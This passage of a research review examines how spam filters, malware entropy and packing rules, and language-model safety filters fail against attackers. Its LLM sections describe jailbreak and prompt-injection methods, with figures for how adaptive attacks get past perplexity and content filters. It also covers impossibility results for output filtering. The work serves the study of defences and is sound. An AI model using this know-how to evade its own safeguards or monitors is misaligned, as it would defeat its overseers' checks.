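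That drawback may now be avoidable. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built a monotone detector for Android malware that relies on the strongest evidence instead of adding all the evidence together. None of the five families of attack they tried got past it, and it performed as well as the best existing detectors on ordinary apps. They tested only attacks that add material, not ones that remove or disguise it, so the result does not cover an attacker who drops a feature.

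### Tests of padding on word-based spam filters

Lowd and Meek measured what happens when spammers pad their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. They trained a naive Bayes filter, the type in the spam game, and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

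In a static test, which uses a fixed set of old messages, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam at the same benign hit rate. The results were different in an adaptive test, in which the attacker responds to the filter.

| | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words needed to get half the blocked spam through, without feedback | 112 | 149 |
| Words needed with feedback from the filter | 29 | 9 |
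| Fall in blocked spam under the strongest attack, before retraining | 87.2% | 99.9% |
| Fall in blocked spam under the same attack, after retraining | none | 0.15% |

A spammer has feedback if they can send test messages and see whether the filter blocks them. The two filters were about equally hard to get past without feedback, but with it, the filter that did better in the static test was much easier to get past than the other, because it gave some words very large weights and a spammer could find those words. Finding the most effective word lists took more than 60,000 test messages, which only a high-volume sender could justify.

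Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried it.

Lowd and Meek set the benign hit rate at 10%, partly because users had mislabelled some of the messages. They briefly tried 5% and found the filters more vulnerable. Real mail services accept only much lower rates, so their filters might be more vulnerable still.

Lowd and Meek found that retraining was the only effective defence, and it restored both filters almost completely. But they tested the retrained filters on the same kind of padding the filters had just been trained on. A spammer with a new list of words would have done better. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that filters could be retrained faster than spammers could find new lists.

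Jorgensen and colleagues looked for a defence that did not depend on retraining. They divided each message into parts and treated the whole message as spam if any part looked like spam. In their best version, one part held the words typical of spam, another the words typical of legitimate mail, and a third the rest. Legitimate words that an attacker added as padding went into the second part and did not change the evidence in the first.

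They tested this on 36,674 messages from a 2006 collection, taken in date order, and added up to 500 legitimate-looking words to half of the spam. They kept precision at 90% throughout.

| Filter | Spam caught without padding | Spam caught with 500 added words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divided messages, best version | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
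| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Only half the spam had padding, so a filter that caught all the ordinary spam and none of the padded spam would score roughly 50%. The standard filters therefore missed nearly all the padded spam. The defence reduced the drop in detection to a few percentage points, but it lowered detection by about two points when nobody attacked.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers divided the messages. When they simply cut each message in half, the share of spam caught fell from 97.2% to 67.3%.

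They also tried a filter that used only words typical of spam. Padding had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam, compared with 98.6% for the same method with all words. Incer and colleagues described the same tradeoff for malware, with a smaller loss in detection.

When the simulated spammer knew which words the filter used and added all the ones typical of legitimate mail to every spam message, the standard filters caught less than 6% of spam. The best version of the defence still caught 74%, but its precision fell to 77%, and Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter defeated for practical purposes. They did not think a real spammer could learn that much about a filter.

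Padding a message, unlike removing a detected feature, leaves all its old features in place, so a rule that blocks on one of them would still catch it. These experiments are therefore better evidence about filters that combine many signals, including those where a base-rate heuristic contributes only part of the score.

### Deep-learning filters

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) tested six deep-learning filters, which learn their own features from the text. Each filter correctly classified between 97% and 99% of unaltered messages in a collection of mail from the energy company Enron.

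The most damaging changes to individual words lowered accuracy to between 55% and 86%, depending on the filter. Two of the six filters scored close to 50%, which is about what a filter would score by giving every message the same label, since about half of the messages were spam.

Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed or masked words that the filters associated with spam, but these changes may also ruin the message for its reader. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, that would count against the spammer, but accuracy doesn't measure it. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, which largely preserves the meaning, accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym. Synonyms harmed the filter far more in the spam game, where the spammer knew the filter's weights and could replace up to 20 words.

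Adding a sentence of legitimate text to spam left five of the six filters above 91% accuracy. Several filters did much worse when the researchers added spam sentences to legitimate mail, but a spammer trying to get messages delivered has no reason to do that.

The filters also struggled with 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages written by GPT-3.5. Five filters each classified between 32% and 46% of the messages correctly. The sixth, which had been trained on a large body of general text before it was trained on email, classified 71% correctly. The messages were not adapted to evade any filter, and even the legitimate ones were artificial. The filters had been trained on much older email, so their poor results may reflect outdated training data more than evasion.

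### The filter's parser

In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, an article in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin, the filter developer Zdziarski (2008) called padding spam with random words or passages from books "a glorious waste of time". According to Zdziarski, spammers had largely given up on confusing the statistics and were attacking the parser, the part of a filter that breaks a message into words or other features. A filter cannot weigh a word that its parser fails to recognise, and image spam may contain no readable words at all.

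Zdziarski gave no measurements, and he had a stake in the subject because he developed statistical filters. Still, his claim about random words agrees with what Lowd and Meek found. Their successful padding used carefully chosen words, and the most efficient kind required access to the filter. Researchers can easily get that access in a laboratory, but a spammer facing thousands of separately trained filters would have to study each one. The experiments show what a well-informed spammer could do, but they did not measure how many spammers did it.

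The parser is a weak point because its rules are fixed. A statistical filter learns new words from new mail, but it usually divides messages into words by rules its developer chose, which are the same in every copy of the software. A method that defeats one copy therefore works against all of them, so a high-volume sender has good reason to develop one. Zdziarski proposed a parser that would learn from experience which characters separate words.

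An attacker may be able to hide even a required feature from the parser. Tong and colleagues found that some attacks on PDF detectors could defeat even conserved features, although the detectors they had hardened on simulated changes withstood those attacks. A developer can write a new rule for the disguise, as with misspelled drug names, but the attacker can then choose a more ordinary disguise.

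### The limits of filtering by meaning

Two papers on language models prove that even a filter that classified messages by their meaning, rather than by surface features, would have limits.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, showed that no algorithm can correctly filter a model's output by its meaning in every case. The argument is related to the classic result that no program can determine in general what other programs will do. They also showed that a filter cannot judge a text if the user and the model share a reversible code that the filter cannot undo, because the same text could then stand for something harmless or something forbidden. A user may also be able to assemble a forbidden result from several individually acceptable answers. These arguments assume that the model is capable enough to use the code and that the user can decode the result.

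Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to prove a different result: there are language models for which no efficient filter on prompts can work. An attacker can easily construct harmful prompts for these models that any such filter would flag about as often as harmless ones, so a flag would carry almost no information. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe and that the filter has less computing power than the model it protects. The second assumption is realistic, since a filter that cost as much to run as the model would be expensive. They also identified a setting in which filtering the model's output is intractable.

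Filters may still be useful against ordinary attackers despite these two results. The first rules out a filter that is always right, but an imperfect filter can still stop most harmful requests. The second proves that models with this weakness exist, but it does not measure how many deployed models have it or how well a given filter performs on the prompts people send.

Both results also leave out the effort an attack takes, which decides the outcome in the spam game. The malicious hit rate of a base-rate heuristic depends on what attackers send, and many of them may reuse an old method because it is easy. Ball and colleagues concluded that filters outside the model cannot provide safety on their own. Their proof supports that conclusion for attackers with the skill to build such prompts, but it does not show how many attackers have that skill or would find the effort worthwhile.

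## Laboratory tests: entropy and packing rules in malware detection

Malware researchers can learn how many attackers drop a feature by collecting real malicious files and checking how many still have it. They have done this for packing, which means compressing or encrypting a program so that it restores itself when it runs, and for the high randomness that packing usually gives a file.

### How packing works

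A packed file contains a short unpacking routine and the original program in unreadable form. When someone starts the program, the routine restores the original instructions in memory and runs them. A scanner that examines the file without running it finds only the routine and a block of scrambled data.

Programmers first used packing to save disk space. Software companies now also pack their products to make them harder to copy or reverse-engineer, and malware authors do it to hide harmful code from antivirus software. Analysts can get past packing by running a program in a test environment and watching what it does. This takes a lot of computing power, so they look for signs of packing that they can check quickly.

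### Measuring randomness

The most common sign is high Shannon entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict the bytes in a file:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with the value *i*, and the sum covers all values that occur. A byte can take 256 values. If a file uses only one of them, its entropy is 0. If it uses 16 equally often, its entropy is 4, and if it uses all 256 equally often, its entropy is 8, the maximum.

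English text has an average entropy of about 4.7, and machine code usually falls between 5 and 7, according to Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2020) in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*. They found an average of 6.2 for the code in 1,000 ordinary Windows programs. Compressed and encrypted data score higher, because compression removes repetition and encryption makes data look random. Many tools and studies therefore treat an entropy of 7 or more as a sign of packing.

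### Two base-rate heuristics in a row

A tool that treats high entropy as a sign of malware relies on two base-rate heuristics. The first is to treat a high-entropy program as packed, on the assumption that unpacked programs seldom have high entropy. The second is to treat a packed program as malicious, on the assumption that harmless programs are seldom packed. Rules against encoded scripts and software packages often use similar reasoning.

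A weakness in either inference weakens the whole rule. Let *a* be the share of malicious programs that are packed and *c* the share of harmless ones. Let *e* be the share of packed programs with high entropy and *f* the share of unpacked ones. If entropy depends only on whether a program is packed, the malicious hit rate *m* and the benign hit rate *b* differ by

*m* − *b* = (*a* − *c*)(*e* − *f*).

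If either bracket is close to zero, the rule flags malicious and harmless programs about equally often, however well the other inference holds.

### High entropy in unpacked programs

An unpacked program can contain data that looks random, such as a compressed image. Li, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*, measured how often such data triggers the entropy rule. They tested the rule on 6,038 unpacked programs that come with Windows and 22,108 unpacked programs from SourceForge, a site for open-source software. They also tested it on 14,553 packed malicious programs that Mantovani and colleagues had selected for low entropy.

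A tool can measure entropy over a whole file, over each section (such as the code or the images), or over a small window that moves through the file.

| Threshold and unit | Windows programs flagged | SourceForge programs flagged | Low-entropy packed malware missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0, whole file | 2.0% | 16.6% | 99.97% |
| 7.0, section | 18.4% | 28.3% | 99.97% |
| 7.0, window | 25.3% | 42.5% | 30.6% |
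| 6.5, whole file | 19.9% | 29.6% | 71.4% |
| 6.5, section | 38.9% | 45.4% | 44.3% |
| 6.5, window | 46.7% | 59.4% | 9.5% |

The two figures of 99.97% don't measure how common low-entropy packing is, because the test included only malware that scored below 7. In the other rows, the strictest setting catches about nine in ten of these programs, but it also flags about half of all unpacked harmless software.

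The rule's false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless programs it is tested on. At the usual threshold, the rate is 2% on Windows files, an eighth of the rate on SourceForge programs.

In another test, Li and colleagues applied the threshold of 7 to 3,776 programs packed with standard packers, and the rule missed 23.7% of them. Their own detector, a language model trained on machine instructions, missed 1.0% of these programs and 4.7% of the low-entropy malware, and flagged 0.3% of unpacked programs. However, its training data already included some low-entropy packing. The detector also addresses only the first inference, because it estimates whether a program is packed, not whether it is malicious.

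### Packed malware with low entropy

Mantovani and colleagues studied the malware that an entropy rule lets through. They randomly sampled 50,000 malicious Windows programs submitted between 2013 and 2019 to VirusTotal, which checks files with about 70 antivirus products. More than 20 products had flagged each program, and every program had an entropy below 7, both overall and in each section.

To find out which programs were packed, the researchers ran each one for up to 40 minutes on a virtual machine, a simulated computer. They recorded every memory location the program wrote to and checked whether it later ran instructions from any of them. A program that writes instructions and then runs them has probably unpacked itself. They ignored very short pieces of such code, as well as code from shared system libraries. They also discarded 3,705 programs that had done too little to be judged,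 which left 46,295.

Of these, 14,583 (31.5%) used packing that kept their measured entropy low. Another 5,386 (11.6%) contained high-entropy data that the selection checks had missed. In a separate set of 476 programs from targeted hacking campaigns, 15% used low-entropy packing.

The 31.5% figure may be slightly low. Li and colleagues later found 1,484 programs in the same collection that were labeled "not packed" but unpacked themselves when run. Including them would raise the share to about 35%.

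The 31.5% figure is the share of low-entropy malware that is packed. The entropy rule's miss rate is a different quantity, the share of packed malware that has low entropy. If, for example, 30% of all malware had low entropy and 75% of all malware were packed, low-entropy packed programs would make up about 9.5% of malware, and the rule would miss about 13% of packed malware. The study did not measure how common low-entropy malware is, so the true miss rate could be quite different. It does show that low entropy is poor evidence that a malicious program is unpacked.

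### Other ways to recognise packing

Mantovani and colleagues then tried common tools on the same programs. Some look for signatures, which are byte patterns or names left by particular packers. Others use general rules about unusual file structure. The researchers also trained classifiers on every feature that 15 earlier studies had proposed for detecting packing without running the file. The ranges in the table cover different splits between training and test data.

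| Method | Packed programs flagged | Unpacked programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PEiD | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| Manalyze, signatures | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Manalyze, general rules | 57.3% | 22.9% |
| Neural network, all features | 84–88% | 6–7% |
| Random forest, all features | 67–71% | 0.2% |

Here, a signature match made it *less* likely that a program was packed. This is partly because of how the programs were selected. Signatures are written to detect well-known packers, whose output normally has high entropy, so their matches on low-entropy programs are mostly false. Some signatures are also too general. Cisco's security research group, Talos, gives the example of a widely shared signature that identifies 7z.exe, an ordinary file-compression tool, as packed.

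Of the two trained classifiers, the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, missed about three packed programs in ten. But it so rarely flagged unpacked ones that a flag multiplied the odds that a program was packed by more than 300. The neural network missed fewer packed programs, but its flags multiplied the odds by only about 13. Earlier studies had reported much lower miss rates, including 2.5% using entropy alone, but their collections probably contained few low-entropy packed programs.

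### When malware authors adapted

High entropy is an incidental feature, because malware writers found ways to lower it and still hide their code. Packing is closer to the conserved features that Tong and colleagues looked for in PDF files, since unpacked malware exposes its code to scanners.

The dates allow only a rough estimate of how long the change took. Lyda and Hamrock proposed entropy as a test for packed malware in 2007. Mantovani and colleagues write that in 2010 researchers discussed ways to lower it, but their reference list dates that study to June 2012. In 2012, another group reported that the Zeus malware family used simple countermeasures against entropy checks. The large sample shows widespread use of such methods between 2013 and 2019.

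So at most five years passed between the first publication of the test and the first countermeasures in real malware. Zeus's developers may have made the change well before anyone reported it. Mantovani and colleagues say such programs are increasing in number, but they pooled seven years of samples and gave no figures by year. To measure how fast one attacker reacts, researchers would need the date when a product began to flag the feature and a dated series of programs from that attacker.

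The makers of Detect It Easy, a popular tool for identifying packers, responded by lowering its entropy threshold from 7.0 to 6.5 to catch more of these programs. In tests by Li and colleagues, the same change applied to whole files raised the share of unpacked SourceForge programs flagged as packed from 16.6% to 29.6%. Two other tools use a threshold of 7.4 to avoid false alarms.

### Packing in harmless programs

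The second inference, that a packed file is malicious, fails because much harmless software is also packed. For *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) obtained about three years of files from a security company's customers around the world. About 75% of the malicious files were packed, and so were up to 50% of the harmless ones. They also cite Rahbarinia and colleagues, who studied 3 million downloads from 2014 and found an even smaller gap between the packing rates of malicious and harmless files.

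Two later collections give similar results. *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification* (Gibert, Totosis and colleagues, 2024) examined a research collection from 2019 and 2020, and *ViPER* (2026) describes one with 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless programs.

| Source | Malicious programs packed | Harmless programs packed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
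| Rahbarinia and colleagues | 58% | 54% | 1.07 |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | 75% | up to 50% | 1.5 or more |
| Gibert and colleagues | 61.6% | 52.2% | 1.18 |
| *ViPER* | 76.2% | 73.1% | 1.04 |

Definitions of packing differ. *ViPER* counts installers as packed, which may explain its high figure for harmless programs. But packing is not rare in harmless software in any of these collections. SpamAssassin, by comparison, requires a ratio of at least 19 for a new rule.

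These figures allow an estimate of how well the two inferences work together. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a threshold of 7 or more for entropy flagged 76.4% of programs packed with standard packers and 17.3% of unpacked ones. At the packing rates from Gibert and colleagues, the combined rule would flag 53.7% of malicious programs and 48.1% of harmless ones. If one program in 1,000 is malicious, a flagged program would have a 0.11% chance of being malicious, compared with 0.10% before the test. The estimate combines data from separate collections and assumes that the entropy rule works equally well on packed malware and packed harmless software. The combined rule would perform worse if malware used low-entropy packing.

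### Antivirus products and packed harmless files

Many antivirus products nevertheless treat packing as a sign of malware. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 program files from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with a commercial product that software companies use to protect their code, and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten products flagged 564 of them, or 92%. The originals were standard parts of Windows, so packing is the only plausible reason the products flagged them.

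False positives on packed files were already a problem in 2013, when Lakshman Nataraj packed 16,663 harmless Windows files with four packers. For three of the packers, at least ten antivirus products flagged 96.7% of the files.

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether six machine-learning products that examine files without running them flagged packed malware more often than harmless packed files. For each packer, they submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files. The products flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files, depending on the product and the packer. In every combination, the share of malicious files flagged was within two percentage points of the share of harmless ones, so a flag was almost no help in telling whether a packed program was malicious. One product, for example, flagged 81.5% of the harmless files from one packer and 81.7% of the malicious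 files.

Gibert and colleagues repeated the test with eight such products and found large differences between packers. Six products returned usable results for UPX, a free and very common compression tool, and flagged between 2% and 49% of the harmless files packed with it. All eight flagged between 78% and 99.9% of the harmless files packed with a commercial protection tool. With another packer, two products passed almost every harmless file but also every malicious one, apparently because they classified files by the packer instead of the program inside.

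VirusTotal discourages using its service to compare products, and neither study ranks products by name. The results are better evidence of a tendency common among products than of how any one product performs on a customer's computer.

### What classifiers learn from packed files

Products may get this tendency from their training data. To see how, Aghakhani and colleagues trained their own classifiers, mainly random forests, on up to 56,543 features of each file. They used 50,724 real programs and 341,444 more that they made by packing those programs.

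A classifier trained on unpacked harmless programs and packed malware made few mistakes on those two kinds of program, but it flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs, compared with 2.6% of unpacked ones. In a more extreme test, the researchers used one group of packers for the harmless training files and another for the malicious ones, then swapped the groups in the test files. Accuracy never exceeded 12.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the classifier had learned to recognise the packers.

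Gibert and colleagues found that the direction of the bias depends on which packed files are in the training data. Adding packed malware but no packed harmless software made their detectors more likely to flag both harmless and malicious packed files, while adding only packed harmless software made them more likely to pass packed files, including malicious ones. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) still describes an excess of packed malware in training data as a reason classifiers learn irrelevant features.

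A classifier did considerably better when Aghakhani and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of packed and unpacked harmless programs, together with malware packed with the same tools. It flagged 9.7% of harmless programs and missed 5.3% of malicious ones. This result contradicts many experts' assumption that packing hides everything useful from a scanner. Most packers leave some parts of a file readable, and those parts differ between harmless and malicious programs. But the differences may have little to do with what a program does. When the researchers encrypted entire programs, the classifier still got 72.7% right, largely because the harmless files in the collection tended to be bigger.

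Even so, a benign hit rate of 9.7% is nearly ten times SpamAssassin's limit for a single rule, and that classifier had been trained on the packers it was tested on. The researchers also trained classifiers on eight packers and tested them on a ninth, repeating this for each packer. The classifiers flagged between 5% and 17% of harmless files for six of the nine packers, and 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. In the worst case, the classifier relied on version information that most packers leave readable but the one being tested removes. All nine classifiers missed less than 5% of malware, so the main problem with unfamiliar packers was false alarms.

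A classifier trained only on files the researchers had packed themselves missed about 42% of real-world packed malware and flagged 7% of packed harmless programs. Malware authors often write or modify their own packers, so a sample of commercial and free packers does not represent the ones they use well.

Training on equal numbers of packed harmless and packed malicious files did not solve the problem for Gibert and colleagues either. They trained five detectors on 18,000 files of each kind (packed and unpacked, harmless and malicious). The detector that did best on unpacked files flagged only 0.4% of the harmless ones, but it flagged between 6% and 98% of packed harmless files, depending on the packer.

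Most of these tests were static. In one adaptive test, Aghakhani and colleagues altered 2,494 malicious files that a classifier had caught, and the classifier then missed all but 11 of them.

### Newer data and inherited labels

Researchers often label their training data with the verdicts of antivirus products, so the products' mistakes can carry over to new classifiers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent large public collection, which contains 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. The collection labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it and harmless if none do, and it excludes files in between.

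Under this rule, a packed harmless program that even one product flags cannot be included in the collection as harmless, and one that many products flag will probably be included as malware. If products still behave as they did in the Windows 10 test, a classifier trained on EMBER2024 could learn to treat packing as a sign of malware, and a test on the same collection would count its false alarms as correct detections.

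Joyce and colleagues did not test for this bias, and the collection's labels make it hard to test. The labels include the names of packers for 99,235 malicious files but no packing information for harmless ones. Other researchers would have to obtain the original files and check which are packed.

The collection is more useful for studying change over time, because its test files are all newer than its training files. A classifier trained on the first 52 weeks caught 94.5% of the malware from the next 12 weeks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. It did worse on 6,315 malicious files that every product had initially missed. The chance that it rated a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one fell from 99.7% to 95.4%.

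Joyce and colleagues conclude that their features hold up well over short periods. But the classifier uses more than 2,500 numbers to describe each program, so attackers could drop one feature within those 12 weeks without changing the overall score much, even though a rule that depended on that feature alone would fail.

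## Laboratory tests: filters on language models

Jailbreaks are inputs meant to make a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. An early filter against them worked much like the entropy rule for packed programs, but it measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable the words in a prompt are to a language model. The filter flagged prompts with high perplexity because people seldom write them.

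### How a perplexity filter works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of each token from the ones before it. For a text of *t* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Fluent text has low perplexity because most of its words are easy to predict.

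A filter that measures perplexity over a whole prompt can miss a short strange string in a long ordinary text. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20 and the next 20 each have a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 50, although the strange part alone has a perplexity of 5,000. Some filters therefore also measure perplexity in short windows and flag a prompt if any window scores too high.

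In 2023, researchers published a program that searched for token strings that made a model answer forbidden requests. The program chose tokens for their effect on the model, whether or not they made sense together, so the strings looked like gibberish and had very high perplexity.

### Tests on machine-made strings

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used that program to make 1,407 attack prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, while most of the about 175,000 harmless prompts they tested scored far lower. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, particularly ones with foreign words, mathematics, program code or spelling mistakes.

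Alon and Kamfonas considered false positives a significant problem but did not report what share of harmless prompts their filter flagged. The scores they did report imply that a threshold of 1,000 flagged roughly 0.2% of harmless prompts, and a threshold of 400 about 1%. They reduced the problem by also using prompt length, since the attack prompts were long and the strangest harmless ones were very short. A classifier that used both features caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test, with almost no false alarms, but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, which read like ordinary text.

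Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the same kind of attack on five models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Their perplexity filter caught nearly every machine-made string. It also flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless prompts when it scored the whole prompt and 8.9% when it scored windows of ten tokens. For the windowed filter, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which model calculated the perplexity. The researchers set the threshold at the highest score in a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter flagged any harmless prompt that scored higher.

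If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that flags 6.3% of harmless prompts raises about 630 false alarms for every attack, even if it catches every attack. Jain and colleagues concluded that a service could not reject that many harmless prompts. They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

In Jain and colleagues' adaptive test, the attack program failed to make strings that were both fluent and effective, and the windowed filter still stopped about 80% of the program's strings. The researchers left open whether better programs would succeed.

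### Attacks in fluent text

In October 2023, less than two months after Alon and Kamfonas posted their study, other researchers published an automated attack that used fluent text. This interval does not measure how quickly attackers reacted to the filter, because high perplexity was an incidental feature of one attack method. The human-written jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's study were already fluent, so attackers who used them had nothing to change.

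Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured how much filtering hinders attackers who adapt to it. They built a much simpler filter, based on how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text, and set it to pass 99.9% of ordinary text. It stopped almost all the existing gibberish attacks, but attacks adapted to it often succeeded. The table shows the results of the strongest attack on one model, Llama 2 7B, for 50 harmful requests.

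| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Median computation per attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Token pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| Perplexity from a language model | 62% | 23.4 × 10¹⁶ operations |

The simple filter raised the cost of an attack by about 50%. Because fewer attacks succeeded, the cost per successful attack roughly doubled. The effect was smaller on most other models. Across ten models and 300 requests, the average success rate fell only from 89% to 82%.

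Attacks took nearly seven times as much computation against the filter that used a language model as they did with no filter, but they succeeded just as often as against the simple filter. Boreiko and colleagues argued that such a filter gives a false sense of security, because it makes attacks slower to find without making the model harder to fool. In the spam game, extra effort can be enough to make an attacker give up. But even the largest amount of computation here would take one modern AI chip less than an hour, so it would deter only people who expect to gain very little.

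A stricter threshold, set to flag 5% of ordinary text, kept the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B at or below about 25%. At any threshold, how many harmless requests the filter rejects also depends on who uses the service. When the researchers translated 300 plainly worded requests, the standard filter rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. The requests were harmful, but the filter measures only how unusual the wording is, so it would probably reject harmless requests in those languages about as often. The filter's token counts came from mostly English text.

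### Six filters against known jailbreaks

Newer filters classify prompts by what they are about instead of how strange they look. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six filters on ten published jailbreak methods and seven language models. They collected 417 harmful prompts and, for each, wrote or selected a harmless prompt on the same topic. The table shows how the filters classified these prompts before any jailbreak method was applied to the harmful ones.

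| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a general-purpose reasoning model | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

These harmless prompts were harder to classify than ordinary traffic. One asked for a history of bomb technology, and its harmful counterpart asked how to make a bomb. Most services would therefore see far fewer false alarms. The exact rates are also uncertain, because a chart in the same paper shows GradSafe's rate as 2%.

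The main result was that nearly every jailbreak triggered at least one filter, through either the prompt or the model's answer. PromptGuard adds nothing to this result because it flagged every harmless prompt, so it did not distinguish them from attacks. Without it, the result depends mainly on o3, which missed at most 9% of the prompts for any combination of jailbreak method and model. LlamaGuard missed up to 48%, and OpenAI's moderation service missed up to 81%.

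"Caught by at least one filter" doesn't account for harmless prompts blocked by mistake. A service that blocked every prompt flagged by any of the other five filters would block between 14% and 43% of these harmless prompts, depending on how much the filters' mistakes overlap. Running o3 on every prompt would also cost about $9,600 per million prompts and take about seven seconds per prompt, compared with a fraction of a second for LlamaGuard.

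### Static and adaptive results

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The study in which filters caught nearly every jailbreak used ten attack methods that took no account of the filters, so it estimates what happens when people reuse known attacks. The adaptive tests estimate what a skilled attacker can do after studying a particular defence.

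Xin and colleagues also ran a small static test and a small adaptive test with the same attack program, model and filter. Without a filter, the program succeeded 97.6% of the time. OpenAI's moderation service reduced the success rate to 28.4% when the program ignored the filter, but only to 88.3% when the program adapted to it. The filter therefore stopped about 71% of otherwise successful attacks in the static test and less than 10% in the adaptive one. Adapting took little extra effort, raising the average number of rounds from 2.0 to 3.4.

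A deployed filter faces some mixture of these attackers. If one attacker in ten adapted, the success rates in that test would average 34%. If half adapted, the average would be 58%. It could rise further if attackers shared the prompts that worked, because anyone could then use an adapted attack without having to develop it. Laboratory tests cannot measure what share of real attackers adapt, and the impossibility results for filters show only what an attacker could do in principle.

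Tests on browser agents, models that read websites and act on them for a user, suggest that many real attackers send much weaker attacks than they could. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected prompt injections, instructions hidden in material a model reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. Most came from web pages that a deployed browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. When the researchers replayed the injections unchanged against current agents, some succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks. After an automated system adapted them to each agent, the success rate averaged 79% and reached 95% in the worst case. These tests measured the agents' own resistance, not a filter's.

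Some detectors perform better in adaptive tests. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one that tracks how a model's internal representation of a prompt changes during processing. It caught 95% of jailbreaks on one model while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, and still caught 85% in an adaptive test on another model. The researchers designed that test themselves, so a stronger attack may exist. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about 2% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks, even at the 95% detection rate.

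### Harmless text with trigger words

A detector trained on examples can learn a base-rate heuristic that nobody programmed into it. If a word such as "ignore" is common in prompt injections and rare in the harmless training text, the detector may treat the word itself as a sign of attack.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) compared how often words appeared in a collection of injections and in harmless prompts. They kept 113 words that were much more common in injections and that human reviewers also associated with attacks. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. These sentences make up NotInject, a test set of harmless text that a rule based on those words would wrongly flag.

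| Detector | Injections caught | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Fmops | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Deepset | 91.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

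The effect of trigger words is clearest in ProtectAI v2, which flagged NotInject prompts three times as often as ordinary harmless ones. PromptGuard, Fmops and Deepset flagged most harmless prompts of either kind, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. LlamaGuard 3 had almost no false alarms on NotInject but missed most injections. It is designed to detect harmful subject matter, which an injection doesn't have to contain.

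Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard, was much better balanced than the other small detectors, but it still flagged about one in seven ordinary harmless prompts. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, renamed the detector and reported a similar lead over earlier detectors.

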